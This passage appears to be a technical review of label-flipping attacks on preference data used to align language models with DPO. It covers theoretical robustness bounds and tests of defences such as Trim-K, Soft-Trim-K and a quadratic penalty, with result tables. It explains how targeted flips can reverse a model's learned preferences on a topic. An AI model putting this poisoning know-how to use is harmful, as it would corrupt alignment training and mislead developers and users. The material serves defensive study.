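Smoothing weakens false and honest labels by the same 40%, because both enter through the same term, so the attacker's share of the total influence does not change. In the medical example, smoothing at 0.2 moves the fitted gap from −0.41 to −0.24, which still has the wrong sign. Backward correction at 20% instead moves it to −0.69, exaggerating the false majority just as it exaggerated the bias towards GPT-4's answers.

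Forward correction and the sigmoid loss reduce a label's influence only when the model already scores one response in the pair clearly higher than the other. That helps when the model learned this difference from honest labels. But if false labels outnumber honest ones on a topic, the model learns the attacker's preference, and both methods discount the honest labels instead. In the medical example, forward correction ends at −0.69, like backward correction, and the sigmoid loss keeps widening the gap in the attacker's favour. R³M's outlier terms have the same weakness, since they also act only on labels that strongly conflict with the model's scores.

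The constant shift also sets a minimum number of labels the attacker must flip. If features have length at most 1, a single flip moves the total gradient by at most 2β. To make a chosen policy the solution, the flips must cancel the clean gradient at that policy, so the attacker needs at least as many flips as the length of that gradient divided by 2β. Yang and colleagues note that a smaller β weakens each flip. It weakens honest labels equally, however, so lowering β is not a defence in itself.

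### Guarantees when an attacker controls a share of the labels

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) proves an upper bound on the true reward lost when an attacker can inspect the data and change at most a share α of the labels. The analysis covers backward correction with linear rewards and log-linear policies. One part of the bound shrinks as 1/√n with n comparisons, while another depends on α and does not shrink. More data can therefore overcome random flips at a known rate, but it cannot reduce the bound for an attack to zero.

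The permanent part grows with √α in general, and with α if the comparisons vary enough along every feature. For α = 1%, these are 0.1 and 0.01 before multiplying by the constants. The constants are large because both bounds contain the factor 1/(σ(B)σ(−B)), where B is a limit on the size of the true reward gaps. This factor is about 9.5 for B = 2 and 57 for B = 4.

Zhou and colleagues also consider labels deliberately flipped at random, at a known rate, to protect annotators' privacy. If the attacker acts after the flips, the permanent part is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ε), the same factor that enlarges the shift in the table. If the attacker acts first, the flips multiply the attack's effect by 1 − 2ε on average and the correction restores it to its original size, so the extra factor disappears.

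In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) allow the attacker to alter the outputs as well as the labels. Their method repeatedly fits the reward to the share 1 − α of comparisons that it explains best, until the fit stops improving. It then uses a reinforcement learning method that tolerates corrupted data. Their main cautious version chooses a policy that does well even under unfavourable rewards that still fit the data.

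If the comparisons vary along every feature, the loss of true reward is almost proportional to α. Under a weaker condition, the loss grows with the fourth root of α, which is 0.32 when α is 1%. Under a different condition, it grows with √α. Variety matters because an attacker's flipped labels can outnumber the honest ones on a feature that only a few comparisons test. Zhou and colleagues report that the proof for the most favourable case mistakenly left out the factor for large gaps. The July 2026 version of Mandal and colleagues' paper does include an exponential factor in that bound.

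All these results assume linear models. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee for more general policies by replacing the logistic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. This squared loss never exceeds 1, while the logistic loss can. Flipping a label changes the slope of the squared loss by exactly as much as it changes the slope of the sigmoid loss, but the squared loss, unlike the sigmoid loss, can recover preference probabilities from clean labels.

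The permanent part of this guarantee is again proportional to √α, but it covers a weaker attacker, who cannot concentrate on one topic because each label independently has a chance α of coming from a bad source. The attack in the medical example turned a 60/40 split into 40/60 by changing only 0.2% of the labels. Under this guarantee's assumptions, the same change would require α to be one third for the whole dataset.

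### Removing the pairs where a flip would matter most

Yang and colleagues designed their defence, Trim-K, for concentrated attacks. They give each pair an impact score equal to the size of the shift that flipping its label would cause, which is β times the length of v. Flipping a label changes only the sign of v, so the developer can compute the scores from the attacked data before training. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores, whether or not their labels are false, and runs ordinary DPO on the rest.

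They bound how far the resulting gradient can be from that of DPO on the full clean dataset. For any set of at most K flips, the distance is at most

trimming bias + K · δ / (N − K),

where δ is the highest score among the remaining pairs. The trimming bias is the error from losing K pairs, and it would exist even if every label were honest. The other term covers flips among the pairs that remain. In terms of the scores alone, the trimming bias is at most (K · δ + S)/N, where S is the sum of the removed scores.

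The bound does not show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Without a defence, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most S/N, and the score-only bound for Trim-K is always larger than that. Suppose a developer removes 48,000 of 160,000 pairs, and that the removed pairs have scores of 1 and the rest have scores of 0.5. The limit for ordinary DPO is 0.30. Trim-K lowers the surviving attack effect to 0.21 but adds a trimming bias of up to 0.45, so its total is below 0.30 only if the actual bias is below 0.09. If all scores were equal, even the surviving effect would be larger than without trimming, because fewer honest pairs would remain to offset the flips. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not rank the methods.

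Dividing a limit on the gradient by the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum, gives a limit on the policy. When the curvature is low, a small shift in the gradient can move the solution a long way, so they also test versions with a quadratic penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the reference weights. The penalty adds λ to the curvature, but it also keeps the policy from learning everything it could from clean labels.

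Soft-Trim-K keeps all the pairs and reduces the weight of the top K. The pair with rank r gets the weight

exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ).

In the main experiments, K was 48,000 and τ was 20,000. The highest-scoring pair kept 9% of its weight, the pair halfway down the top group kept 30%, and the last pair in the group kept almost all of its weight.

### Tests with 30% of labels flipped

Yang and colleagues ran their main tests on 160,000 comparisons from SHP, the dataset based on Reddit votes. A fixed text encoder supplied 384 features for each response. They flipped 48,000 of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test, and gave Trim-K the exact number of flips.

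They flipped labels in three ways. One test used random flips, and another put all the flips on the pairs with the highest impact scores. In the targeted attack, the attacker tried to push the policy as far from the reference as clean training would, but in the opposite direction. The table gives the KL divergence between each final policy and the one that ordinary DPO learned from clean labels, measured on 100 candidate responses per prompt. Lower is better:

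| Method | No flips | Random flips | Flips on highest-impact pairs | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
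| Dr. DPO | About 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

In the column without flips, the developer correctly sets K to zero, so both trimming methods reduce to DPO. WDPO and KLDPO are DPO variants designed for preference data that differ from the population the system will serve.

Robust DPO, which uses backward correction, did best by far against random flips, where its assumptions hold. Under the targeted attack, it ended almost four times as far from the clean policy as ordinary DPO. With the flip rate set to 30%, the correction multiplies the influence of every label by 2.5. This restores the clean signal to its original strength when flips are random, but strengthens the wrong signal when the attacker has reversed the overall signal. Dr. DPO gives more weight to pairs the model already fits, which can favour the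 false labels once the model has learned them.

Trim-K was very effective when the flips fell on the highest-impact pairs, but this test favours Trim-K because trimming those pairs removes every false label. The remaining 0.018 is entirely trimming bias. Under the targeted attack, Trim-K did worse than no defence. It removed only 42% of the false labels, so the flip rate among the remaining pairs fell only from 30% to 25%. It also removed about 28,000 high-impact unflipped labels that had been counteracting the attack.

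The penalty produced most of the improvement under the targeted attack, lowering DPO's divergence from 0.289 to 0.130. Trimming lowered it further to 0.118. Removing the same number of pairs at random left divergence 0.009 higher than trimming did, so the impact scores helped. With clean labels or random flips, removing random pairs worked better than removing high-impact ones, which suggests that the pairs Trim-K discards are more informative than average.

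The penalty may do little more than hold the policy near its starting point, the reference policy. The target was 40.3 from the clean solution in weight space, and the reference was halfway between them, about 20.2 from the clean solution. Trim-K with the penalty ended 21.2 from the clean solution and Soft-Trim-K with the penalty ended 21.5 away, compared with 30.7 for ordinary DPO. By this measure, skipping training would have left the policy slightly closer to the clean solution than either method did. WDPO and KLDPO may have low divergences for a similar reason, because they scored about 0.1 with or without an attack.

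The reference policy in this experiment had also learned from the same comparisons before the attack, which makes staying near it safer than it might be in practice. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 comparisons each from SHP, HH and UltraFeedback, this time with all reference weights at zero. They measured the KL divergence on the two responses in each held-out comparison, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table above:

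| Dataset and share flipped | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| SHP, 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH, 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH, 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback, 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback, 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

The penalty helped against large attacks but did more harm than good when the attacker flipped 5% of labels. Adding trimming made little difference in either case. These defences would therefore not help a developer worried about a few hundred false labels in a large dataset, at least by this measure. An average over all prompts could also hide severe damage on one topic.

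### What a wrong budget costs

A developer will rarely know K. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, trimming discards unflipped labels. When Yang and colleagues set K to 48,000 on data with no flipped labels, Trim-K's divergence from the clean policy was 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K's was 0.007. Both errors are smaller than ordinary DPO's 0.041 under 30% random flips, but they came from the defence itself.

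They also fixed the true attack at 20% and varied the assumed budget from zero to 32%. Without the penalty, Trim-K generally got worse as the budget grew, with its divergence on HH rising from 0.082 to 0.110. With the penalty, its divergence stayed between 0.063 and 0.064, because the penalty accounted for nearly all of the reduction in divergence.

One way to choose K is to compare the resulting policies on held-out prompts. In the experiment, this method selected a budget of at least 20% in only 15 of 36 cases. For Trim-K without the penalty, the best choice was usually not to trim. The chosen K therefore doesn't estimate how many labels are false. The selection also used the clean policy as its standard, and a developer under attack would not have that policy.

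### Larger models and new data

In a neural network, the features change during training, so the shift from a flip is no longer constant. It still equals β times a difference between the two outputs, but that difference depends on the current weights. The multiples for smoothing and the corrections still hold at any moment, but the impact ranking can change, and the guarantees for Trim-K do not apply.

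Yang and colleagues tried a network with eight hidden units on top of fixed text features. With 30% of labels flipped in a targeted attack, the divergence was 0.213 for DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K and 0.141 for DPO with the penalty. Trim-K with the penalty reached 0.115, and recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered this to 0.106. The pattern is the same as for the log-linear policy, but results from a network this small are weak evidence of how a language model with billions of weights would behave.

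The flips were also all chosen before training began. Developers often collect new comparisons on the outputs of their latest model, so an attacker can see how the system has changed and choose the next flips accordingly. A limit on the number of flips in one dataset does not account for an attacker who can flip new labels in every round of collection.
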